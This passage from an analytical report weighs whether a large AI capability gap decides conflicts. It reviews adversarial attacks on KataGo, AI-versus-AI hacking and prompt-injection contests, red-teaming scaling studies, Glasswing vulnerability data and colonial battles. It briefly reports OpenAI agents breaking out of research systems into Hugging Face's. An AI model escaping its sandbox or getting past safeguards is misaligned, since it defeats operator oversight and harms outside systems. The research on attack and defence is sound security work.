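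Another objection is that the victim couldn't learn from its losses. The copy of KataGo under attack would lose to the same ring a thousand times, while a person would probably become suspicious after the first few losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during the contest, but they didn't test any. In their nine rounds, whichever side had trained last usually won, and the defender's training took much less compute. This suggests that a defender that learned as quickly as its attacker might hold its own in a long series of games, although it would have to notice each new attack first.

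If a single defeat can decide a conflict, the defender can't rely on learning from defeats. It would have to recognise the danger during the attack, and KataGo usually rated itself as winning until its ring of stones was almost lost. But the attacker would also have only one attempt, and without a copy of the defender to practise on, it couldn't be sure that the defender had the flaw.

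## Experiments that set AI attackers against AI defenders

The attackers that beat KataGo had practised thousands of times against a copy of it. Researchers have also set AI attackers against AI defenders in simulated computer networks, chat systems and strategy games, usually with far less practice. A direct test of whether a large capability gap decides a conflict whichever side attacks would have a much stronger AI attack a weaker one, then swap their roles and keep everything else the same. Most experiments do only part of this. Some compare attack and defence using equal models, while others change the model in only one role.

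### The same model on both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 hacking matches in which both teams used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The teams in each match had identical computers with the same security flaws. Each team ran two agents, one to attack the opponent's machine and one to protect its own, so there were 46 attacks and 46 defences. Attackers earned points for finding flags, hidden strings that prove they got in, and defenders earned points for keeping their services running.

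With no capability gap, the roles should account for any systematic difference. But the size and even the direction of that difference depend on what counts as a successful defence:

| What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|
| The attacker gets into the machine | 28% (13 of 46) |
| The defender fixes at least one flaw | 54% (25 of 46) |
| The defender fixes a flaw and keeps all services running | 24% (11 of 46) |
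| The defender does both and the attacker never gets in | 15% (7 of 46) |
| The attacker never gets in, whatever the defender does | 72% (33 of 46) |

Balassone and colleagues compare the first row with the next three. The defenders' lead of 54% to 28% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it disappears once they also have to keep their services running. Defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw.

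An attacker can still get in when the defender fixes a flaw, either by using a second flaw or by getting in before the fix. The strictest definition also counts a defence as a failure if nobody got in but the defender fixed nothing. The last row, which follows from the first, counts a defender as successful if it keeps what it holds, as in the earlier example of the province. The defenders won easily by that standard. A hospital that can't switch off its systems would care more about the third row.

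The matches lasted only 15 minutes, which was rarely enough for a complete attack. Twelve of the 23 ended in draws, and only one attacker gained full control of a machine. Defenders had the administrator password for their machine, while attackers had only an address. People had to redirect the agents at times, and some of the researchers work for the company that develops the agent software. Newer models would probably do better in both roles, so the comparison between roles is more useful than the percentages.

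A later paper with the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), again used one model throughout but gave strategic guidance to a team's attacker, its defender or both. Guiding only the attacker didn't make up for leaving the defender unguided.

### More than 600 pairs of unequal models

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied the capability gap between attacker and target. They tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets and measured how often the attacker got the target to comply with a harmful request within 25 attempts. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

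For a given target, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve. An attacker far behind its target rarely succeeds, its chances rise steeply as it catches up, and they level off when it is well ahead. This is the contest formula from earlier, with a model's capability measured as its odds of answering an exam question correctly. For example, a model that gets 75% right has odds of 3 to 1. The median curve corresponds to m = 1.73 and k = 2.2, which gives these results:

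| Gap in exam odds | Example scores | Stronger side wins as attacker | Stronger side wins as defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% and 50% | 31% | 69% |
| 3 times | 50% and 25% | 75% | 94% |
| 10 times | 62% and 14% | 96% | 99% |

The first row is for two equal models, so it shows only the advantage of defending. A gap of about 1.6 times is enough to make the stronger side the favourite whether it attacks or defends. The curve, like the Elo formula, is built to approach 100%, so the last row is less certain than the middle one.

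In this study, the capability gap explains most of the variation in how vulnerable models were to attack. A target's exam score alone accounts for 83% of the variation in its vulnerability to its most successful attacker, if four early Llama models from Meta are left out. These exceptions matter a lot for the claim about capability gaps because they resisted much stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the models had unusually heavy safety training. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even harmless requests, which makes a model harder to attack but also less useful. Later Llama models fit the overall trend.

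An exam score is also only a rough measure of the relevant skill. Attack success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the exam than with the science and mathematics parts, perhaps because these attacks depend on persuasion. The median curve would presumably shift if the attackers had more attempts or better methods.

Exam scores seem to predict even less in hacking. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports how several models did on a security exam and in attack-and-defence matches. The open model Qwen3-32B scored 88% on the exam, one point less than alias1, a model made by the researchers' own company. But when each model used its own agent software, Qwen3-32B lost every match, while alias1 won 30%, drew 50% and lost 20%. The matches used only two different machines. Each team attacked and defended at the same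 time, so it's unclear which role Qwen3-32B was worse at.

The agent software may explain part of that difference. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested a very small model on a program with nine planted flaws. The model found all nine with a full set of supporting software, but without the handcrafted parts of that software it couldn't use any of them to trigger a crash. The capability gap between two models can therefore be very different from the gap between the systems built around them.

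### Three leading models in both roles

When the models are closer in ability, the role matters more. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 945 contests. The defender had an ordinary task, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker wrote part of the material it had to read. The attacker won if the defender broke a specific rule, for example by revealing a password, within 15 rounds. Each cell in this table covers 105 contests across 21 scenarios:

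| Attacker | Success against Opus | Success against GPT-5.4 | Success against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 14% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini | 7% | 7% | 23% |

Attackers won 108 contests (11%), and the defender was the clear favourite in every pairing. Opus beat Gemini in 21% of its attacks, while Gemini beat Opus in 7%. On the Elo scale, those results make Opus about 115 points stronger than Gemini and give the defender an advantage of about 345 points, so the role mattered about three times as much as the gap between these two models. The experiment can't show whether a much larger gap would outweigh the defender's advantage.

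The average also hides large differences between tasks. In one scenario, a coding assistant had to protect an earlier user's password. Opus gave it away in nine of 15 contests, compared with one of 15 for each of the others. In another, the defender had to judge a research paper after reading a reply from its authors. Gemini fell for forged approvals in eight of 15 contests, and the other two never did. Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 60 contests per defender:

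| Attack success against | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a password | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Judging a paper | 0% | 2% | 43% |

Opus was the weakest defender in the first scenario and the strongest in the second, so a single score for defensive skill couldn't predict both results. An enemy that can choose the task has an advantage that the overall ranking doesn't measure, as in the ring attack on KataGo.

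Some of these weaknesses were also easy to fix. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. In the paper scenario and another involving forged authority, successful attacks fell from 23 of 90 to none. In the password scenario, attackers won 18 of 45 contests with or without the added paragraph.

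The rules favoured attackers by letting them remember their earlier attempts, while the defender started afresh each round. Attackers' success rates were 1% or lower against every defender in the first round, and were still rising when the contests ended after 15 rounds. In a separate test, attackers with a memory of earlier rounds won 13 of 36 contests and attackers without one won none. In another set of scenarios, letting the defender remember as well cut attack success from 57% to 31%. This is some evidence that, as the previous section suggested, a defender that adapts during a contest would be much harder to beat.

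The attackers also faced no penalty for failing. Outside the laboratory, someone might notice the second or third suspicious message and block the sender. The secrets were invented and the defenders couldn't take real actions, so the results may not apply to systems that control money or machinery.

### Giving the defender a bigger model

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, tested one attacker against different filters protecting a chatbot that held invented secrets. One filter design checked messages in several stages, and the other used a model's answer to a single yes-or-no question. Each design ran on a large model from the French company Mistral and on one about forty times smaller.

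With the most vulnerable chatbot, the single check let 63% of attacks succeed when it used the large model and 70% when it used the small one. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, those figures were 4% and 13%. The multi-stage filter stopped every attack on both chatbots, whichever model it used. Some chatbots hardly needed a filter, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro no attacks succeeded even against the weakest defence.

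The design of the filter and the choice of chatbot therefore explain far more of the variation than the size of the defender's model. The experiment gives little evidence on whether attacking or defending is an advantage, because the models never switched sides. Size is also a doubtful measure of the capability gap here, because the small model may already recognise these attacks almost as well as any model could.

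Most combinations had one run of 30 attacks, so the difference between 63% and 70% is only two attacks. Three runs of one combination gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. The defence's success rate can also be misleading. In one run the single check scored 100% without blocking anything, because the chatbot refused all 30 attacks by itself.

A better model made more difference in a simulation in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026). Four defenders tried to keep intruders out of an area for 40 seconds, and the intruders always used the same cheap model. Giving the defenders' commander a much stronger model cut the share of runs with a breach by 12 percentage points, or by 30 points when one defender was sending false reports.

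The number of intruders mattered at least as much. Across all the teams that used the cheap model, intruders got through in 8% of runs when there were two of them and 44% when there were four. The defenders' organisation mattered too. Under the four network conditions without false reports, intruders breached a team that took orders from a commander in 32% of runs, and a team whose members bid for tasks in 15%. These figures probably understate how often the intruders would eventually have succeeded, because 161 intruders in the four-intruder runs were still alive at the end, and 113 of those were still closing in.

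A simulation in *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) varied the attacker as well as the defender. Replacing an attacker that moved at random with a trained one affected the results more than improving the defender did. But a random attacker has no skill, so the attackers differed in skill much more than the defenders did.

### Swapping a large gap between the roles

Panfilov and colleagues' study comes close to testing this question directly because the open models were both attackers and targets. Its median curve implies that the more capable model wins in either role if the gap is large enough, though the early Llama models are important exceptions. But the study covers a narrow kind of conflict, in which the defender only has to refuse and can never attack in return. The attacking models also had their safety training removed so that they would agree to take part.

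*RuleSmith* (2026) describes a cleaner swap in a small strategy game. One side, the Empire, has farmers and soldiers, while the other, the Nomads, has fast cavalry and earns resources by killing enemy units. Either side can win by destroying the other's city, so these roles only loosely resemble attacker and defender. The players were a model with 2 billion parameters and a version of the same model with 8 billion. The researchers adjusted the rules to favour one side or neither, and played 100 games with each pairing:

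| Rules | Empire wins, two small models | Empire wins, two large models | Large model wins as Empire | Large model wins as Nomads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly even | 53% | 51% | 81% | 76% |
| Favour the Empire | 81% | 75% | 91% | 53% |
| Favour the Nomads | 37% | 29% | 52% | 94% |

Under even rules, the larger model wins comfortably on both sides, which fits the claim. Under the other rules, it wins over 90% of games on the favoured side and only about half on the other. The researchers chose those rules to produce an even contest between unequal models, so the 52% and 53% results are by design. How strongly the rules had to favour the smaller model is more interesting. When it played the Empire, it needed rules under which the Empire wins 81% of games between two small models. That is a role advantage of about 250 rating points, roughly the size of the gap between the models.

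The gap between the two models isn't very large. Three people also played, and won 55 of 60 games against the small model and 48 of 60 against the large one. A much stronger player might have won from the worse side too, but the experiment didn't include one.

The most realistic evidence comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a small model from the researchers' own company. Opus was by far the stronger attacker, capturing 67 of 164 flags in one-hour attacks on eight undefended networks, while alias2-mini captured none.

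As a defender, though, alias2-mini did as well as Opus on two of these networks. Without a defender, Opus captured all six flags on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger one. It captured none on either network when alias2-mini defended with administrator access to every machine. Nobody tested alias2-mini as an attacker against Opus, but it would almost certainly have lost, since it couldn't capture a flag even without a defender. On these two networks, the stronger model would therefore win only when defending.

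This is the clearest laboratory evidence against the claim, but the defenders had passwords and a full description of the network, while Opus had to explore it from outside. The defenders also won largely by blocking traffic. On the larger network they made every server unreachable, which would count as a failure if they had to keep the services running. When a defender protected only one machine, Opus usually went around it and still captured most of the flags.

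Opus did better as an attacker on a more complicated company network. With no defender, it took over 11 of the 13 machines it found in about four hours. Against another copy of Opus, it took over six in 12 hours. Against alias2-mini, it again took over 11, in under five hours. The small model noticed the attack much sooner than Opus had, but it left default passwords in place and eventually locked itself out of its own computer. The attacker won against both defenders, and the capability gap between the defenders determined how much damage it did. The researchers ran the test only once with each defender, and they had written the defenders' instructions with Opus in mind.

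On a military-style network, neither defender lost a machine. Opus blocked the attacker, whereas alias2-mini put its firewall rules in the wrong place, and strong passwords and other existing protections mostly kept the attacker out. These attacks lasted five to seven hours. When Opus attacked the same network with no defender, it needed about 48 hours over five sessions to take over, so a longer attack on the defended network might have ended differently.

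## Software security when one side has the better AI

In the laboratory matches, a defender could shut out a much stronger attacker by making every server unreachable. Companies that defend real software can't do that for long, and most of them depend on others to find and fix flaws in the programs they use. In April 2026, some of the largest software makers got a much better AI model for this work than almost anyone else had. Their experience is the best evidence so far of how much a capability gap helps a defender outside the laboratory.

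### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the attack on HAWK. The organisations used it to search their own and open-source software for flaws. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended access to about 150 further organisations. Chinese and Russian companies couldn't join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

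Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, uses the launch as a natural experiment. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. If we treat these scores as percentages, Mythos Preview's odds of success were about twice those of GPT-5.5 and five times those of GLM-5.2.

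A publicly disclosed software flaw normally gets an entry in a shared international list, with the date and the products it affects. Mosk combined this list with two catalogues of flaws that attackers have used. Mosk mainly compares the 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and after the launch. Subtracting the growth in disclosures at the Chinese firms from the growth at the Glasswing firms removes anything that affected both groups equally.

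On this measure, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, adding 36 flaws per firm per month to the earlier 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose faster, by about 150%.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the Glasswing firms together disclosed an average of about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

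Most of the fall in the exploited share therefore comes from the rise in disclosures. If disclosures rise by 120% and attackers exploit as many flaws as before, the share falls by 55% without anyone preventing an attack. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall as suggestive. A system that predicts exploitation rated the extra flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones, but attackers apparently weren't using them.

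The benefit may come later. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and flaws that companies fix now can't become zero-days next year. The Glasswing firms suffer only about four zero-days a month between them, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within six months.

### What else could explain the results

Mosk's figures on who found the flaws suggest that Mythos Preview wasn't the only reason for the increase:

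| Who found the flaw | Flaws per Glasswing firm per month before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 4 | 32 |
| Outside organisations | 7 | 21 |
| Individuals with no known employer | 11 | 33 |
| Unknown | 7 | 30 |
| All | 29 | 116 |

The total quadrupled, a larger increase than the 120% in the main estimate. That estimate subtracts the growth at Chinese firms and gives each firm's proportional growth the same weight, while the averages in the table depend heavily on Microsoft and Google.

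The firms' own teams found eight times as many flaws, as one would expect if the model was responsible. But individual researchers also found three times as many, and independent researchers had no access to the model. Public AI models were improving during these months too, and publicity about Glasswing may have drawn more people to the same products. Most of the growth in outside reports came from newcomers. Among researchers already active in 2024, those who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Part of the fall may continue an earlier trend.

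The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller, work under strict national disclosure rules, and had no access to any of Anthropic's models, including the public ones. When Mosk allows for a separate jump in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the increase associated with Mythos Preview falls from about 120% to about 63%. The 63% figure may be too low, because some launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

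The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle and Intel. This comparison ends in May, before the programme expanded, and the lead over the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later. Some of the 26 firms might have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations that got access at the launch. The evidence that access increased disclosures is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

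The evidence on attacks is weaker because successful attacks on newly disclosed flaws are rare. In the main comparison, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of disclosure, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Reports of attacks on Chinese products also tend to arrive months later. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the fall in the share of flaws exploited is statistically significant over three months but not over one month. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms but are compatible with a moderate change in either direction.

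### Thousands of reports and a few hundred fixes

In the 100-flaw example, the defender fixed every flaw it found. In practice, somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and check that the repair doesn't break anything. Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures slowed this work at the Glasswing firms, but the data cover only flaws already fixed and published. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

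Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself and lists some of its findings in a public ledger, which the security firm VulnCheck has tracked since it appeared. On 2 November the ledger contained 7,349 of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, which left 5,276 flaws, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of these, 217 were marked fixed, 4,866 were with the software's maintainers, and Anthropic hadn't yet reported the remaining 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's findings grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

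The true number of fixes is probably higher than VulnCheck's count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of these figures, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, compared with about 4% on VulnCheck's count. The ledger also leaves out fixes that Microsoft, Cisco and the other partners make in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may help explain its harsh tone. But even at 12%, most of the reported flaws had no released fix.

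Human review is the bottleneck both for the company that finds flaws and for the maintainers who receive its reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, who are often volunteers and must do the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. He concluded that 19 weren't security flaws and six were of low severity, and he had yet to settle the other nine.

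AI can also repair flaws, but it seems less reliable at this than at finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely blocked every way of exploiting a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models would probably do better. Still, a defender whose AI is twice as good at finding flaws may not be twice as good at removing them.

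### From a fix to a safe computer

A repaired program protects only the people who install it. By convention, a researcher keeps a flaw secret until 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, whichever comes first. Anthropic follows this convention, which is meant to give users time to update. But a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. Mosk cites research in which attacks on a flaw increased by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure. Many organisations update slowly. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the rating agency Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

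In October 2026 this delay caused an emergency for PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The maintainers released fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked a day before the planned release, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). Somebody seems to have known even earlier, because the first attempted attacks date from 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

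Lack of knowledge was only part of the defenders' trouble. A small team of maintainers had known about the problem long before it became public, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). Once the fixes were out, the people who run websites spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed correctly (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Many servers were running outdated versions, which can be hard to update.

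Defenders worldwide rushed to install the fixes (Kerner, *PHP2Shell explained*, 2026), and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass break-ins (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). Defenders had avoided a disaster by installing the fixes quickly, or accepting some disruption until they could, rather than by having better AI than the attackers.

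Organisations that install software fixes late can stay exposed even when the best defenders are well ahead. Suppose attackers need five days to turn a published fix into a working attack. An organisation that installs every fix after 30 days is then exposed for 25 days each time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. A company that installs fixes within 12 hours is safe from these attacks in both cases.

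Better AI at a software maker can make things worse for customers who update late. Mosk's main estimate is that disclosures at the average Glasswing firm rose from 29 to about 65 a month. An organisation that used all of that firm's products and updated 30 days late would have about 65 publicly known flaws open at any time, instead of 29. Those flaws existed before they were disclosed, but attackers had to find them themselves. Attackers don't seem to have taken much advantage of the extra disclosures so far, since the number of exploited flaws hasn't clearly risen.

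### Why attackers may be able to use AI more freely

Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reasons. An attack either works or it doesn't, so an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, and automated systems are good at tasks with such signals. A defender's AI often gets no clear signal, because a week without a breach may mean that the defence worked or that nobody attacked.

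Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a faulty defensive measure can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down however good their AI is.

Software can be fixed quickly when a failed change would do little harm. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman describes asking one of the company's public models to check his personal website. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, in part by moving the site to a different hosting service. If the move had failed, his blog would have been offline for a while, but a hospital couldn't take the same risk by letting an AI move its patient records.

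Chismon's argument is strongest for changes to running systems. It applies less to the search for flaws, where the defender can often confirm a discovery by crashing a copy of the program. The Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also rose about as much as their disclosures of other flaws. Attackers face constraints too. The NCSC says the AI tools now in use are noisy and easy to detect, so an attacker who runs one risks discovery.

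### Capable attackers against ordinary defenders

Glasswing gave the better AI to defenders. Evidence on cases where attackers have the better AI comes from real attacks and tests, and neither source is as systematic as Mosk's data.

In early November, the NCSC's chief executive said that companies were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, while experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers worked faster and more thoroughly than people without such tools, and at low cost, according to Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They reportedly used such a tool in a breach of the European Commission in October.

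But all of the weaknesses they exploited were familiar, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agency gave no numbers, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise is additional attacks and how much is existing attackers switching to AI. Either way, the victims seem to be mostly organisations that had left a weakness exposed, which a patient human might also have found.

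Better-run organisations aren't necessarily safe. Brockman describes how a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He says the incident showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, and most of these incidents involved only basic weaknesses.

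A test by the UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of a better attacker more directly. The institute built a simulated company network that followed many good security practices and didn't deliberately leave a way in. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* appeared on 1 December in reaction to the results, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports:

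| OpenAI model | Result on the test network |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed in every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

The oldest of these models was at most about five months older than the newest. So against a fixed defence, a fairly small improvement in the attacker can turn certain failure into near-certain success. The best model's median cost per success was $168, so lack of money would stop few attackers.

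However, nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended. In the laboratory matches, even a small model could sometimes stop a much stronger one by responding during the attack. The NCSC warns against treating the institute's result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thinks the latest models could possibly, or even probably, break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if somebody responds in time. It advises taking whatever doesn't need to be online off the internet and installing fixes within hours instead of days.

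### A lead that lasts a few months

OpenAI argues that defenders should use the better models while only they have them. Its *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes "a limited window" for repairing weaknesses that have built up over years. OpenAI gives its strongest security capabilities to trusted defenders first. Brockman writes that models anyone can download are only a few months behind, so the advantage won't last unless defenders turn it into something permanent.

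He suggests two ways to do that. AI could write new software with far fewer flaws, and it could prove mathematically that a program has certain security properties, which has mostly been too laborious for people. If this works on a large scale, attackers who later get equally good models will have fewer flaws to find. Many hospitals and water companies still use old software, and neither method does much for it until somebody replaces it.

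OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, and it disagrees with limiting such tools to a small group of partners, which Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says attackers can do real harm even with mid-tier models. If so, a local council with an old server and no AI may already be behind attackers, however good Microsoft's AI is.

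Whether the window is long enough depends on the delays described above. The UK AI Security Institute's work suggests that downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to match the December results during 2027. If a defender finds a flaw on the first day of its lead, the maintainers take the full 90 days to fix it, and an organisation installs the fix three months later, the process takes about six months. By then, attackers may have a model that can find the same flaw. If the fix took two weeks and installation took one day, the organisation would have several months to spare.

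Even a large capability gap can be of little help to a defender if it closes before fixes reach the computers that need them. A stronger model could shorten some of the delay, for example by writing better fixes, but it can't make a volunteer maintainer read a bug report or a hospital restart its servers.

### What follows the gap and what follows the role

How many flaws an attacker or defender finds depends heavily on how good its AI is, but what happens next depends much more on its role. An attacker can use a working method the same day, whereas a software maker has to wait for its customers to install a fix, and most of them don't have its AI or staff. The stronger side therefore has a disadvantage when defending that it doesn't have when attacking. The Glasswing firms had the best model available, yet attackers kept exploiting about as many of their flaws as before, which is consistent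 with this disadvantage.

This is evidence that a defender with a lead of this size, lasting a few months, is not nearly certain to win. A much larger or longer lead might still be enough. The disadvantage also varies between defenders. A company that runs its own online service controls the only copy that matters and can repair it within hours, so most of the delay disappears and the quality of its AI should count for more. A router maker depends on millions of households to update a device they rarely think about.

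How much the capability gap matters also depends on the attacker's aim. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program and 99% of them install a fix before anyone can attack. A criminal who will take any victim still has 100 to choose from, and hardly needs better AI than the defenders have. A spy who wants one particular company's files has a 1% chance of finding that company unpatched. If the company has installed the fix, the spy has to find a new flaw, and then the capability gap matters a great deal.

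## Wars between sides with unequal technology

The Glasswing data cover six months of a lead that competitors were already closing. Past wars include much wider gaps in technology, some of which lasted for decades, and the better-armed side sometimes attacked and sometimes defended. But the effect of technology in these wars is hard to isolate, because training, numbers and leadership usually differed too.

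### Rifles against spears

On 2 September 1898, Herbert Kitchener's Anglo-Egyptian army fought the forces of the Khalifa, the ruler of Sudan, outside Omdurman. Kitchener had 25,800 men, 44 guns and 20 Maxims, an early type of machine gun, according to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*. Ten steamers on the Nile carried another 36 guns and 24 Maxims. The Khalifa probably had around 50,000 men, who charged across open ground. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* reports that about 10,000 of them died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side. Even Egyptian troops with obsolete Martini-Henry rifles stopped charges at 500 yards, far beyond the effective range of the best-armed Sudanese.

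Kitchener was invading Sudan, but at Omdurman he mostly defended. An invader with much better weapons can sometimes get its opponent to attack by marching towards something the opponent feels it has to protect. Kitchener's weapons also worked best in daylight, and the Khalifa waited until morning to attack. War History Online's *Battle of Omdurman* describes how Kitchener had his gunboats sweep the area with spotlights the night before, because his men couldn't have seen distant targets in the dark.

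Nineteen years earlier, the British had lost a camp at Isandlwana in Zululand, now part of South Africa, despite having better weapons. On 22 January 1879 Lord Chelmsford, who was leading a British invasion, took more than half of his column to look for the Zulu army. He left about 1,700 men at the camp, roughly half of them African troops with few firearms. The British soldiers had Martini-Henry rifles and two field guns. Around 20,000 Zulus, armed mainly with spears and some old muskets, attacked and killed more than 1,300 of the defenders. The Zulus probably lost at least 1,000 men.

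That afternoon, between 3,000 and 4,000 Zulus who had missed most of the battle attacked Rorke's Drift, a mission station a few miles away that the British used as a store and hospital. About 150 men held it through the night, with the same type of rifle the British had used in the battle. Seventeen of them died, and the British counted about 350 Zulu bodies afterwards.

The defenders of Rorke's Drift were outnumbered by at least 20 to one, compared with about 12 to one at Isandlwana. But they had enough warning to build walls out of maize bags and biscuit boxes, so spearmen could reach them only a few at a time, as in the narrow pass where Lanchester's square law doesn't apply. At Isandlwana nobody had dug trenches or drawn the wagons into a ring, and the firing line was too thin and too far from the camp.

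Britain, the better-armed side, defended twice within a day against the Zulu army and lost once. Its advantage in weapons was large enough to win when outnumbered 20 to one behind a wall, but not when outnumbered 12 to one in the open with a badly placed line. Britain recovered quickly, sending reinforcements, invading again and beating the Zulu army by July. A state with far more resources can survive a defeat that would destroy a smaller one.

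### The Gulf War and the battle of 73 Easting

In 1991 the better-armed side had to attack, because Iraq had occupied Kuwait the previous August. An American-led coalition of 795,000 troops drove the Iraqis out after six weeks of bombing and four days of ground fighting. The coalition lost 240 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle (1996) calculates in *Victory Misunderstood* that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was itself a famously one-sided victory.

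Some Iraqi units hardly resisted, but Biddle estimates that of the roughly 2,000 Iraqi tanks that survived the bombing, at least 600 fought back. On 26 February, three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, near a map line called 73 Easting. One of these troops, with nine tanks and 12 lighter vehicles, hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the battle, and their fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one man.

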